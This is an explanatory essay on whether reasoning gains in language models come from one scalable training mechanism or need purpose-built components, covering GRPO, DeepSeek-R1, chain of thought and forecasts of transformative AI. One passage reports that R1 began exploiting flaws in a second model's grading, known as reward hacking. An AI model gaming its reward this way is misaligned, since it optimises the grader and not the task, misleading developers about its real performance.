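# Whether reasoning gains in language models come from one scalable mechanism or need specialised architecture

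## How reasoning models work and what the dispute is about

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it gives its answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1, in September 2024, and such models have since improved fast at mathematics, programming and research tasks. Researchers disagree about why, and about how far the improvement will go. Some think step-by-step reasoning rests on one simple mechanism, or "single trick", that developers can scale quickly from a few steps to thousands (the one-mechanism view). Others think hard cognitive abilities need purpose-built components that current language models lack, so the present gains will fall short (the specialised-design view). Which view is right affects how soon we might see transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by automating most research.

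### One token per pass

Language models handle text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of layers. The network takes in the text so far, each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before it, and the final output is a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass and uses the same number of layers for a trivial question as for a very hard one. The small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has 32 layers, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification*.

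The limit matters for sequential reasoning, in which each step depends on the results of earlier steps. In a 32-layer network, only layers 21 to 32 can use a result computed at layer 20, whether in the same pass or a later one. The result can get back to the first layer only as part of a written token. Once the model has written an intermediate result, the next pass takes it as input and can use all 32 layers for the next step. Over 1,000 tokens, the network can chain together up to 32,000 layers of computation. The intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and takes back as input is its chain of thought.

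*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that had to answer at once gave 27. When it wrote the steps first, it got 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps matters or only the extra passes. They had models print a row of dots before the answer, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation that solves the problem. This gave the models more passes but no written results to build on, and scores stayed about the same as without any working. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. The benefit also depended on problem length. Written steps brought little gain or even a loss on problems that take a single operation, but they more than doubled the largest models'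 scores on GSM8K, a harder set of word problems. These results roughly fit the idea that the benefit comes from carrying results forward, though the dots test covers only models that were not trained to use such filler.

### From prompting to o1

In that experiment, Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the models imitated their form without any new training. According to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), an earlier group had used similar written intermediate computations, called "scratchpads", mainly for programs. This kind of prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, the numbers (also called weights) adjusted during training. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than without them.

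Models such as the original GPT-4 improved little when users merely told them to think longer, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI instead trained the chain of thought itself through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for what it produces. It published the results for its o1 model in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on September 12, 2024. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of problems (a table in the same announcement has 9.3%). With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, wrote that o1 "fully realizes" the old instruction to think step by step, because OpenAI applied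 it in training as well as in use.

OpenAI did not publish the method it used to make o1, and it hid the model's raw chains of thought from users. On the day of release, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that o1 thought for seconds and that the company aimed for versions that would think for hours, days or even weeks, according to the fact sheet *o1* (2024). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with nearly the same AIME score as o1, and described in detail how it had made the model.

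### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an intermediate model that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They made it by applying reinforcement learning alone to a base model, which is a model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to reason or follow instructions. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next token on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. This text included a good deal of mathematics and code. The longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), acknowledges that it also included many answers generated by OpenAI's models and posted online. The base model had therefore seen many worked solutions before the experiment began.

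Developers usually then train the model to imitate good answers written by people. Guo and colleagues skipped this stage because they hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. They went straight to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct.

Each round of training starts with a question and an instruction to write the reasoning first and then the answer, each between markers. The model generates 16 answers to the question, which differ because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A program then checks them. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, it runs the code against a set of tests. Answers that follow the required format receive a further reward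 of equal weight, but nobody grades the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because such a program cannot easily check whether a proof is right.

The rewards then feed into a rule called GRPO, for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the rule gives answer $i$ an "advantage":

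$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the format reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to +3.87, so a correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, no answer differs from the average and the question has no effect on the model, so the rule can work only on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

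The update itself changes the weights $\theta$ so as to increase this quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $o_i$ on question $q$, and $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the answers. The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more likely the answer has become. Increasing $J$ makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The clip removes the incentive to move any one answer's probability too far at once. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek gave this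 penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the term slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the update favours every part of a correct answer, including any false starts.

PPO, the older method that GRPO is based on, trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward a partly written answer will earn. These predictions are difficult when the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO replaces them with the group's average reward. This saves memory but requires more sampled answers per question, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

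Guo and colleagues ran the loop for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions and 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in all. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when they took the most common of several answers to each problem. Both scores after training are well above the human contestants' average. The run used 512 graphics processors for about 198 hours, which *DeepSeek-R1* prices at $202,000, excluding pretraining.

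The chains of thought also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the training did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and rose sharply after step 8,000, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment". However, at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length of answers jumped then, so the higher limit may explain part of the change.

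R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added readable examples and further rounds of training to produce R1, the model it released for general use. These changes raised the AIME score only slightly, to 79.8%.

### Two measures

All the AIME percentages above, except the one for majority voting, are pass@1 scores, which measure the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model attempts four problems four times each. It solves one problem every time, two problems once each, and the last one never. Its pass@1 is the average of 100%, 25%, 25% and 0%, which is 37.5%. Its pass@4 is 75%, because it solved three of the four problems at least once. For R1 on AIME 2024, pass@1 was 79.8% and pass@64 was 90.0%. A high pass@k doesn't guarantee a usable answer, because someone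 still has to identify which attempt is right. But it does show whether a model can produce correct solutions at all, even if it is a base model that seldom does.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. For example, a model that completes 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 10% of day-long tasks has a time horizon of one hour. The model itself may take three minutes or all night to do a one-hour task. It is also not reliable on such tasks, since it fails at half of them.

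### What "one mechanism" can mean

Four different things go by the name of the mechanism, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

"Mechanism" can mean a way of computing, in which the model writes tokens in series and each pass builds on what earlier passes wrote. Prompting alone can produce this, as the apples example shows, so it does not depend on reinforcement learning. It also differs from making many separate attempts, because separate answers cannot build on one another. Majority voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%, far below what R1 achieved with one long chain. The two models differ in much besides the length of their working, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a longer chain.

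"Mechanism" can also mean a training method, in this case rewarding the model for answers that pass a check. GRPO, the rule used to train R1-Zero, is short and added no new component to the network, so R1-Zero has the same architecture as its base model. But the rule adjusts 671 billion parameters, and its simplicity doesn't guarantee that the computation they learn is simple too. A supporter of specialised design might add that training did rely on a separate component, the program that checked the answers.

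Other people mean a behaviour, the habit of checking one's work and backing out of dead ends. OpenAI says o1 learned to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one fails. Models can also acquire this behaviour without the training method. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning transcripts from a partly trained R1, and these models acquired much of the reasoning ability by imitation. The style of a chain of thought is also weak evidence about what produced it. DeepSeek deliberately gave R1 its first-person style through the examples it prepared, and it warns readers not to mistake that style for human-like intelligence.

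Finally, the mechanism can be a small change to the weights. On this reading, the base model already has nearly all the abilities it needs, and training adjusts it slightly so that it uses them. Testing this requires comparing the network before and after training, because high scores cannot show whether it is true.

A mechanism can be simple in any of these senses and still fail to scale. Epoch AI calls the outcome-only reward simple and remarkably effective, but expects it to work best where answers are easy to check, and thinks most economically valuable tasks are not like that. For helpfulness and writing, where no rule can mark an answer right or wrong, DeepSeek used a second model to supply the reward. It used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because with more steps R1 began to exploit flaws in the second model's grading, a failure known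 as reward hacking. Guo and colleagues expect the method to be very successful wherever answers can be checked reliably, and describe extending it to other tasks as an open problem.

Adding a purpose-built part makes a system less simple, but the system can still turn more computation into better results. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 93% by drawing 1,000 answers to each problem and ranking them with a separately trained scoring function. The accuracy of o1 alone also rose steadily with computation, but OpenAI plotted computation on a logarithmic axis, so each similar gain in accuracy required multiplying the amount of computing.

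## The case for one scalable mechanism

The phrase "single trick" comes from Rafael Harth, who doubts the idea. Harth published *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* on the online forum LessWrong in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Harth thinks the human mind has one part that generates thoughts and another that assesses them, and that language models have only the generator. Harth guessed that R1 and OpenAI's o3 could manage about four reasoning steps that depend on one another, but admitted to making the number up. On that basis, AI might need another 15 years to match what a smart person can work out in ten. But Harth conceded that sequential reasoning might be a single trick, and that models might get "from 4 to 1000 in two more years".

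### From 3 steps to 1,000

One commenter replied that this idea had been their first thought, and that there was "probably no big difference" between reasoning for 3 steps and reasoning for 1,000. This is plausible because each further step in a reasoning model is another run of the same network on a longer text.

The commenter did see one difference, which is that someone who takes 1,000 steps has to organise them and check the work along the way, or much of it will be useless. But they thought training could teach this too, since developers can now run a model on the same problem many times and see which ways of breaking it up lead to right answers. Suppose some of a model's attempts at a geometry problem begin by proving a smaller result, while others go straight into algebra. If the first kind succeeds more often, a training rule like GRPO will make that opening more likely, without anyone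 having to tell the model that smaller results are useful.

Working out which steps helped gets harder as the chain of reasoning gets longer. A 1,000-step attempt earns a single mark, just as a 3-step one does, so the developer may need far more attempts to identify the useful steps. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* makes a similar point about problems that require new concepts. Enough reinforcement learning should in principle solve such a problem, but so would a program that wrote proofs at random, so what matters is how fast the necessary computation grows.

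Harth expected difficulty to rise exponentially with the length of the argument, partly because R1 kept rechecking things it had already got right. Another commenter offered the simpler explanation that DeepSeek's training did nothing to encourage short working, so it made sense for R1 to do extra checking. That fits DeepSeek's published method and removes one of Harth's reasons, but it doesn't show that difficulty grows slowly.

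### The overhang

The commenter who saw little difference between 3 steps and 1,000 also expected steep gains. According to Harth, language models went from worse than humans to better than humans at producing ideas within a few years, but their overall performance lagged because they were poor at judging those ideas. If so, the commenter wrote, AI is in a "thought generator overhang", where models already produce good ideas and any progress in picking them out should raise performance sharply.

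An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a model's proposal for each step is right half the time. If the model always uses its first proposal, it completes the task about once in 1,000 tries. If it instead makes five proposals per step, and a perfect judge picks a right one whenever there is one, each step succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%, and the whole task succeeds 73% of the time. With a judge that misses the right proposal one time in ten, the task succeeds only 25% of the time. Much of the gain therefore comes only when the judge is close to perfect.

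With a perfect judge, longer tasks need few extra proposals. A task of 1,000 such steps would succeed 78% of the time with 12 proposals per step. But if the judge is wrong at 1% of the steps and nobody repairs the damage, the model will complete all 1,000 steps only about 4 times in 100,000. Success on long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether models can find and fix their earlier mistakes. People can do this up to a point. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion remarked that a person who thinks about a problem for a month takes many wrong turns, and that these barely affect the result if the person reliably catches them.

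The overhang argument also assumes that the model sometimes proposes the right idea. If it almost never does, a better judge will rarely have the right idea to pick.

### Dull humans and Einstein

The expectation of a sudden rise long predates reasoning models. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own scale places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end and continues far to the right. He argues that the distance between the two humans is "tiny, in the space of brain designs", because they have the same brain parts and differ at most by some minor genetic tweaks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly wrote that a dull and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted on organism.earth).

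If this is right, an AI that reaches the level of a dull person should pass Einstein soon afterwards, because its developers will have little left to design. People who lose track of an argument after a few steps also have the same kind of brain as people who can work on a theory for ten years, which suggests that long chains of reasoning require better tuning and more practice, not new parts.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein belonged "way off on the right". Harth objects more narrowly, and thinks the prediction was roughly correct for producing ideas, where models improved very quickly, but wrong for intelligence as a whole, because judging ideas is a second ability that didn't improve at the same rate.

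The argument also has a gap, because a small distance between two human brains is little evidence of how far a language model is from either of them. The village idiot and Einstein share the parts that Yudkowsky lists, but a language model may have no equivalent for some of those parts. A supporter of specialised design can agree that the two people are close in intelligence and still expect AI to take a long time to approach their level.

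### The bitter lesson

The historical case for doing without specialised architecture comes mainly from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computing power have proved most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Sutton argues that this is because computation keeps getting cheaper. Most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to do better. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

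In chess, one of Sutton's examples, most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the system that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Some of those researchers complained that this was only brute force. Sutton's second lesson is that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so developers should stop trying to write them in by hand and should instead build in only the methods by which a system can discover them for itself.

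For reasoning models, the lesson suggests that developers should reward right answers, add computation and let the network find its own way of judging its thoughts, rather than design a thought assessor by hand. R1-Zero fits this fairly well, since DeepSeek didn't grade the model's reasoning, yet it still came to check its own work more during training.

The lesson is a generalisation from past cases, though, and built-in knowledge may stay ahead for many years before a general method overtakes it. It also leaves open which general method will win. Sutton expects it to be systems that learn more as people do, not today's language models. Dwarkesh Patel put this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a February 2026 interview. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei called it an interesting puzzle that probably doesn't matter, because what a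 model picks up from the text in front of it falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning.

### Money and talent

Even if Harth is right that judgement is what models lack, several commenters didn't see why it would take long to supply. One found it believable that the AI companies lacked a good thought assessor, but very unlikely that they would identify the problem, put their best people on it and then fail for a decade. That would make judgement uniquely hard compared with the abilities models have already acquired. Another asked what made it different from the many functions that transformers had already learned.

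Harth questioned which year to count from. AI research began in 1956 and produced the transformer 61 years later, so one could expect an equally important idea about judgement to take another 61 years. Harth didn't believe that figure, but thought it no worse than counting from 2019, when AI first somewhat resembled general intelligence. The reply was that calendar time is a poor measure when effort is growing so fast. Companies could now raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and within a couple of years might spend as much on AI as everyone had spent in its entire history. They could hire researchers in any field that might be relevant, from neurobiology to philosophy, even if most of the money was wasted.

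The industry has moved quickly towards reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, interviewed Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a company that helps AI developers train their models. Rane said that reinforcement learning was part of more than half of the company's training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. But this training relies on many separate practice environments. To teach a model to use banking websites, for example, trainers must build a mock-up that covers almost every step a user might take. Rane said there was proof of some generalisation beyond the trained tasks, but also "fundamental limitations".

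Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes a further obstacle. It is easy to check whether an AI has ordered the right item from a shop's website, yet models have improved much more slowly at using computers than at programming. Patel argues that this is because a developer can give 1,000 agents identical copies of a programming project but can't send 1,000 agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would block them. Developers can build replicas of popular sites, but this takes a lot of labour. Money should eventually solve this problem, but the mechanism is still more expensive to scale than its simple training rule suggests.

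### The argument as premises

The argument as a whole needs roughly five premises. All are at least partly empirical.

1. A long piece of reasoning consists of short steps that models can already take, plus the organisation and checking that hold them together. This is partly a matter of definition, since one can cut almost any thought into pieces until each piece looks easy. The empirical part is false if there is some kind of step, such as inventing a useful new concept, at which models keep failing however much training they get.

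2. Rewarding right answers teaches models to organise and check their steps, and the skill carries over to longer problems and to problems that no program can mark. This is false if further training keeps raising scores on tasks like those in the training set while performance elsewhere stays flat.

3. Models already produce the right ideas often enough that judgement is what holds them back. To test this, researchers can let a model attempt a hard problem thousands of times and have experts or a proof checker look for a success, which amounts to measuring pass@k with a very large k. The premise is false if the right idea almost never turns up.

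4. The network needs no purpose-built component. Sutton's history supports this, and Yudkowsky's comparison supports it more weakly. It is false if a system with a separate assessor beats a general model that uses the same amount of computation, and keeps its lead as both get more.

5. Laboratories will remove any obstacle that remains within a few years of identifying it. A well-known bottleneck that survived many years of heavy spending would refute this.

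Someone who expects transformative AI soon doesn't need all five. If models turn out to require a separate assessor, the one-mechanism view would be wrong about the design, but laboratories might still build an assessor quickly enough for transformative AI to arrive when the view's holders expected. Fast progress alone therefore can't confirm the view, because it also matters how developers achieved that progress.

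Harth thought two or three years might be enough to mostly confirm or refute the "single trick" view, which would be between early 2027 and early 2028.

### Who holds the view

Few people defend every premise, but Patel thinks the leading laboratories are betting on most of them. The bet, as Patel describes it, is that a model that learns millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will also learn to solve problems in general, and will be able to work for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity. Believers expect more training to make up for other weaknesses, such as models needing vastly more examples than people do. The developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. Patel doubts that the bet will fully succeed.

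Amodei is close to the strong form of the view. He says he wrote an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in 2017, two years before Sutton's essay, and that he still believes the hypothesis. The document lists seven things that matter, beginning with raw computing power and the quantity of data. He discussed how the hypothesis applies to reinforcement learning in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). According to a Chinese summary of the interview by WaytoAGI, he said that reinforcement learning improves with scale in the same log-linear way as pretraining, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computation. He gave a 50% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and 90% within ten.

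Sebastian Bubeck of OpenAI argues that the company's training methods are not specific to mathematics, so progress should follow in other sciences, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. He considers mathematics a good test of long reasoning because a single mistake invalidates a proof, so a model must be able to find and fix its own errors.

Others share the optimism about timelines without clearly sharing the explanation. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, took part in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to 张's Chinese report on the discussion, *我們距離RSI还有多远？*, Schulman thought AI might surpass top human experts within three or four years at all the mental work that can be done on a computer. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten was less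 sure in the same conversation. O'Neill asked how far transformers trained with reinforcement learning are from the best learner a chip could run, and worried that current AI might be unable to invent what comes next.

More moderate versions of the argument have been common since 2025. An Epoch AI essay from early that year estimated that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining. That left room to increase the budget by several orders of magnitude. The essay compared this to DeepMind's rapid scaling of its Go programs before they beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It gave a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would be better than any human mathematician at proving or disproving arbitrary statements within 30 days, but predicted that automating all valuable work would take further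 breakthroughs, including in long-term memory and robotics. A contributor to a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten said that "kind of trivial hacks" had been enough to make models think deliberately, and guessed that a single-digit number of similar advances might be enough for general intelligence.

Predictions that AGI would arrive soon became common after o1 and o3, but opinion swung back toward longer timelines in the second half of 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. One forecaster, writing in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), began 2025 with a 25% probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and later lowered it to about 15%. Their probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

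By October 2026, top researchers in industry were often telling Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, that they expected AI to outperform them at their jobs within a few years. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks they are generalising from one area. Models are getting much better at engineering, which will make experiments far easier to run, but Lambert doesn't expect this to make the models very different in nature.

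Some prominent insiders have given up on the idea that one scalable mechanism is enough. Jerry Tworek, known at OpenAI as a "reinforcement learning maximalist", believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece. He now thinks it has not led to general intelligence and is working on a new architecture, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes similar doubts from Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and from the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who says the field is back in an "age of research". The article adds that scaling still works very well and that there is little hard evidence it will stop soon.

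## The case for specialised design

### A generator and an assessor

In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Harth argues against a single scalable mechanism by distinguishing between generating thoughts and assessing them. In Harth's account, the thought generator is unconscious and produces the ideas that pop into a person's head. The thought assessor is conscious and deliberate, and people use it when they mull over an idea and slowly realise that it is worse than it first seemed.

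Harth counts even reasoning models such as o1, o3 and R1 as generators alone, meaning that they have no part specialised for judging ideas, though they may still be able to judge them. The "million trillion dollar question", according to Harth, is whether they can do without such a part.

The idea goes back to Sarah Constantin's essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, written after the release of GPT-2, which compared the model to a person who is tired and not paying attention. Harth thinks the comparison explains several weaknesses. GPT-2 got the grammar and mood of a scene right but muddled the details. Later models were bad at introspection and had more trouble with what they had said 30 seconds ago than with their training data. They particularly struggled with sequential reasoning, where the first thing that comes to mind is rarely enough.

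Harth thinks fairly few problems require sequential reasoning, because people and models can guess the answers to surprisingly many questions in one go. Most questions on the last IQ test Harth took were ones Harth either answered immediately or never answered. If most benchmarks are similar, high scores on them reveal little about the assessor. But hard research does require sequential reasoning, so an AI without it would not be generally intelligent. One weakness of this argument is that whenever models master a task, a supporter can say the task only needed a generator.

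One commenter found the generator the more impressive of the two parts. Harth replied that intuitions about difficulty tend to be backwards. People used to expect AI to be good at reasoning and bad at humour, creativity and intuition, but language models turned out closer to the reverse. Harth suspects that people overrate the difficulty of what their minds do unconsciously, because they can't see how it works, and that conscious abilities are harder to build. Language models may fit this pattern, but older software doesn't, because computers mastered long division and chess calculation, which people do consciously, long before they could write a readable paragraph.

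### The seven-card puzzle

Harth's worked example is a puzzle that needs several dependent steps and probably doesn't resemble a well-known problem, but is about as easy as such a problem can be. Seven cards lie in a circle, each with a number on it. Four adjacent cards each have two neighbours with the same number, and the other three have neighbours with different numbers. The task is to name a sequence that fits.

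Using the same number nearly everywhere gives five cards matching neighbours instead of four. Giving four adjacent cards matching neighbours this way takes six 0s, as in 0-0-0-0-0-0-X, and the seventh card then also sits between two 0s.

It helps to number the positions 1 to 7 and let cards 2 to 5 be the four with matching neighbours. Card 2 sits between cards 1 and 3, so those two must be equal. In the same way, card 2 equals card 4, card 3 equals card 5, and card 4 equals card 6. The sequence must therefore have the form

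$$a,\ b,\ a,\ b,\ a,\ b,\ c$$

Each of the three remaining cards needs two different neighbours. Card 7 sits between $b$ and $a$, card 1 between $c$ and $b$, and card 6 between $a$ and $c$, so $a$, $b$ and $c$ must all be different. Harth's solution is 0-1-0-1-0-1-2.

Harth gave the puzzle to several models and published the first transcript from each. On April 17, 2023, GPT-4 guessed an answer immediately and got it wrong. After OpenAI updated the model that June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning but still got the answer wrong. On other attempts the updated version occasionally solved the puzzle, which the old one never did. A DeepSeek model other than R1 wrote a very long answer, checking its conclusions and backtracking. It found the key idea several times but still gave a wrong sequence. R1 also wrote a very long answer, and it solved the puzzle.

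Harth divides this history into three stages, in which models first guessed, then wrote a chain of reasoning, and finally checked the chain and started again if it failed. Unusually, Harth considers the June 2023 update a bigger step than the one from GPT-4 to o1.

One puzzle with a transcript or two per model is weak evidence, and it arguably favours the other side, because the models went from failed guesses to a correct solution without anyone adding an assessor. Harth accepts that a generator can in principle do any sequential reasoning if it keeps reading its own output and every mistake is caught. The puzzle also requires little judgement. Harth notes in a footnote that one can solve it mechanically by writing down seven different letters and changing one for each of the four equalities.

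### Three types of sequential reasoning

Harth therefore places the real difficulty elsewhere, and distinguishes three types of sequential reasoning. Each type is a subset of the one before.

- **Type A** is sequential reasoning of any kind, such as deducing which cards must be equal, or calculating that a chess move is bad.
- **Type B** is sequential reasoning whose correctness is hard to verify. A chess player who has no computer to consult might retreat a bishop to e2 so that it can go to f1 after castling. The plan may be sound, but the player can't easily prove it.
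- **Type C** is the invention of a new concept that makes a problem easier to think about. Dietary fibre, for example, is a single idea that covers many different molecules and makes nutrition easier to discuss.

In early 2025 Harth thought that models could do a little type A reasoning, and that they were arguably much worse at type B and worse still at type C. The boundaries between the types are blurry. Models labelled the seven cards by whether each card's neighbours matched, which looks like inventing a concept, but they had seen similar labelling millions of times in training. They probably also did some type B reasoning in chess, but their training data contained so much chess that the skill might not carry over to anything else.

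Type C matters most to the argument because concepts let people avoid long chains of reasoning. According to Harth, humans are rather bad at type A, yet their work implicitly relies on hundreds or thousands of steps, most of them hidden inside concepts. Harth's example is GPT-4o's two-sentence proof of a theorem about abelian groups, a basic structure in algebra. The proof is short because it uses Pontryagin duality and other ideas that mathematicians had already worked out, so the model, Harth writes, "inherited 99% of the work".

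Harth also wrote that models clearly couldn't yet do long autonomous research. That remark is now out of date. In November 2026, thezvi's *AI #196*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, reported that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. But a program can check such a proof, and Harth worries more about fields where feedback is scarce. In a section marked as extremely speculative, Harth proposes that people differ in "philosophical intelligence", the ability to handle problems with no clearly relevant training data, such as choosing a career or a research direction. Harth found that models answered such questions with a summary of popular opinion and couldn't tell the good ideas from the bad.

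Training is likely to produce this ability only if it helps solve hard problems, but usefulness alone is not enough. Harth made a similar argument about whether models will learn to find new problems for themselves, pointing out in *All of Rafael Harth's Comments + Replies* that telepathy would be very useful to social animals, but evolution hasn't produced it. The comparison is a little unfair, since no animal is telepathic, whereas human brains show that good judgement is physically possible. Supporters of the one-mechanism view still have to show that training can find this ability in a transformer.

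### The tower of concepts

Another commenter in the discussion under *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* put the point about concepts more strongly. People learn addition, then multiplication, which relies on addition, then the distributive law, which relies on both, and later modular arithmetic. The commenter preferred to think of this as building upwards rather than as a sequence, and said that humans, not only clever ones, can reliably add a great many levels, although it takes them a long time. Even getting around in the world and using tools requires "giant towers of concepts", on this view.

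Language models can use modular arithmetic, but the commenter argued that humans built the tower and handed it to them "on a silver platter". The commenter doubted that models, including o3, could have built it from scratch, and didn't expect them to be able to until AI research moved to a different paradigm. Harth took the milder position that progress on type A doesn't directly show how models will do on type C, but is still somewhat relevant because the two are related.

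The argument shows that skill with existing concepts is poor evidence of the ability to create new ones, but it is less persuasive as evidence that models lack this ability. No individual human built the tower either. It took a huge number of people many centuries, and each learned most of what they knew from others. A fairer comparison would be with a large population of models that could store their discoveries and pass them on.

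### What the two-part model rests on

Harth leaves the central claim largely unargued. The post includes the objection that its account of generation and assessment is vague, underspecified and insufficiently justified, and Harth agrees. A proper defence would take more than 20,000 words, so Harth chose to publish with a "shaky foundation" rather than not at all. Harth also says the claim isn't a fringe idea, and refers readers to a series of essays on valence by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes.

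A commenter who knew of no specialised brain mechanism for criticising earlier thoughts asked what the claim was based on. Harth answered that the only evidence so far was the resemblance between language models and people who aren't paying attention, and that it would be fair to reject the post for that reason. Harth also gave the theory some credit for explaining why language models weren't already superhuman, but probably not enough to convince anyone.

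The resemblance between language models and distracted people is not enough to support Harth's argument. A distracted person still has whatever people use to judge their thoughts, but is not using it. If language models are similar, they may need training to use what they already have rather than a new component. Constantin was also comparing distracted people to GPT-2, which did not write a chain of thought and was not trained to check its work.

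When someone wrote that many people desperately want language models to be less important than they are, Harth admitted to being one of them and to worrying that this clouds their judgment.

### Other accounts of what is missing

Many critics who share Harth's conclusion would say a different part is missing. Transformer distinguishes between researchers who blame the structure of language models and those who blame how developers train them. The difference matters because a new training method could spread through the industry much faster than a new kind of network.

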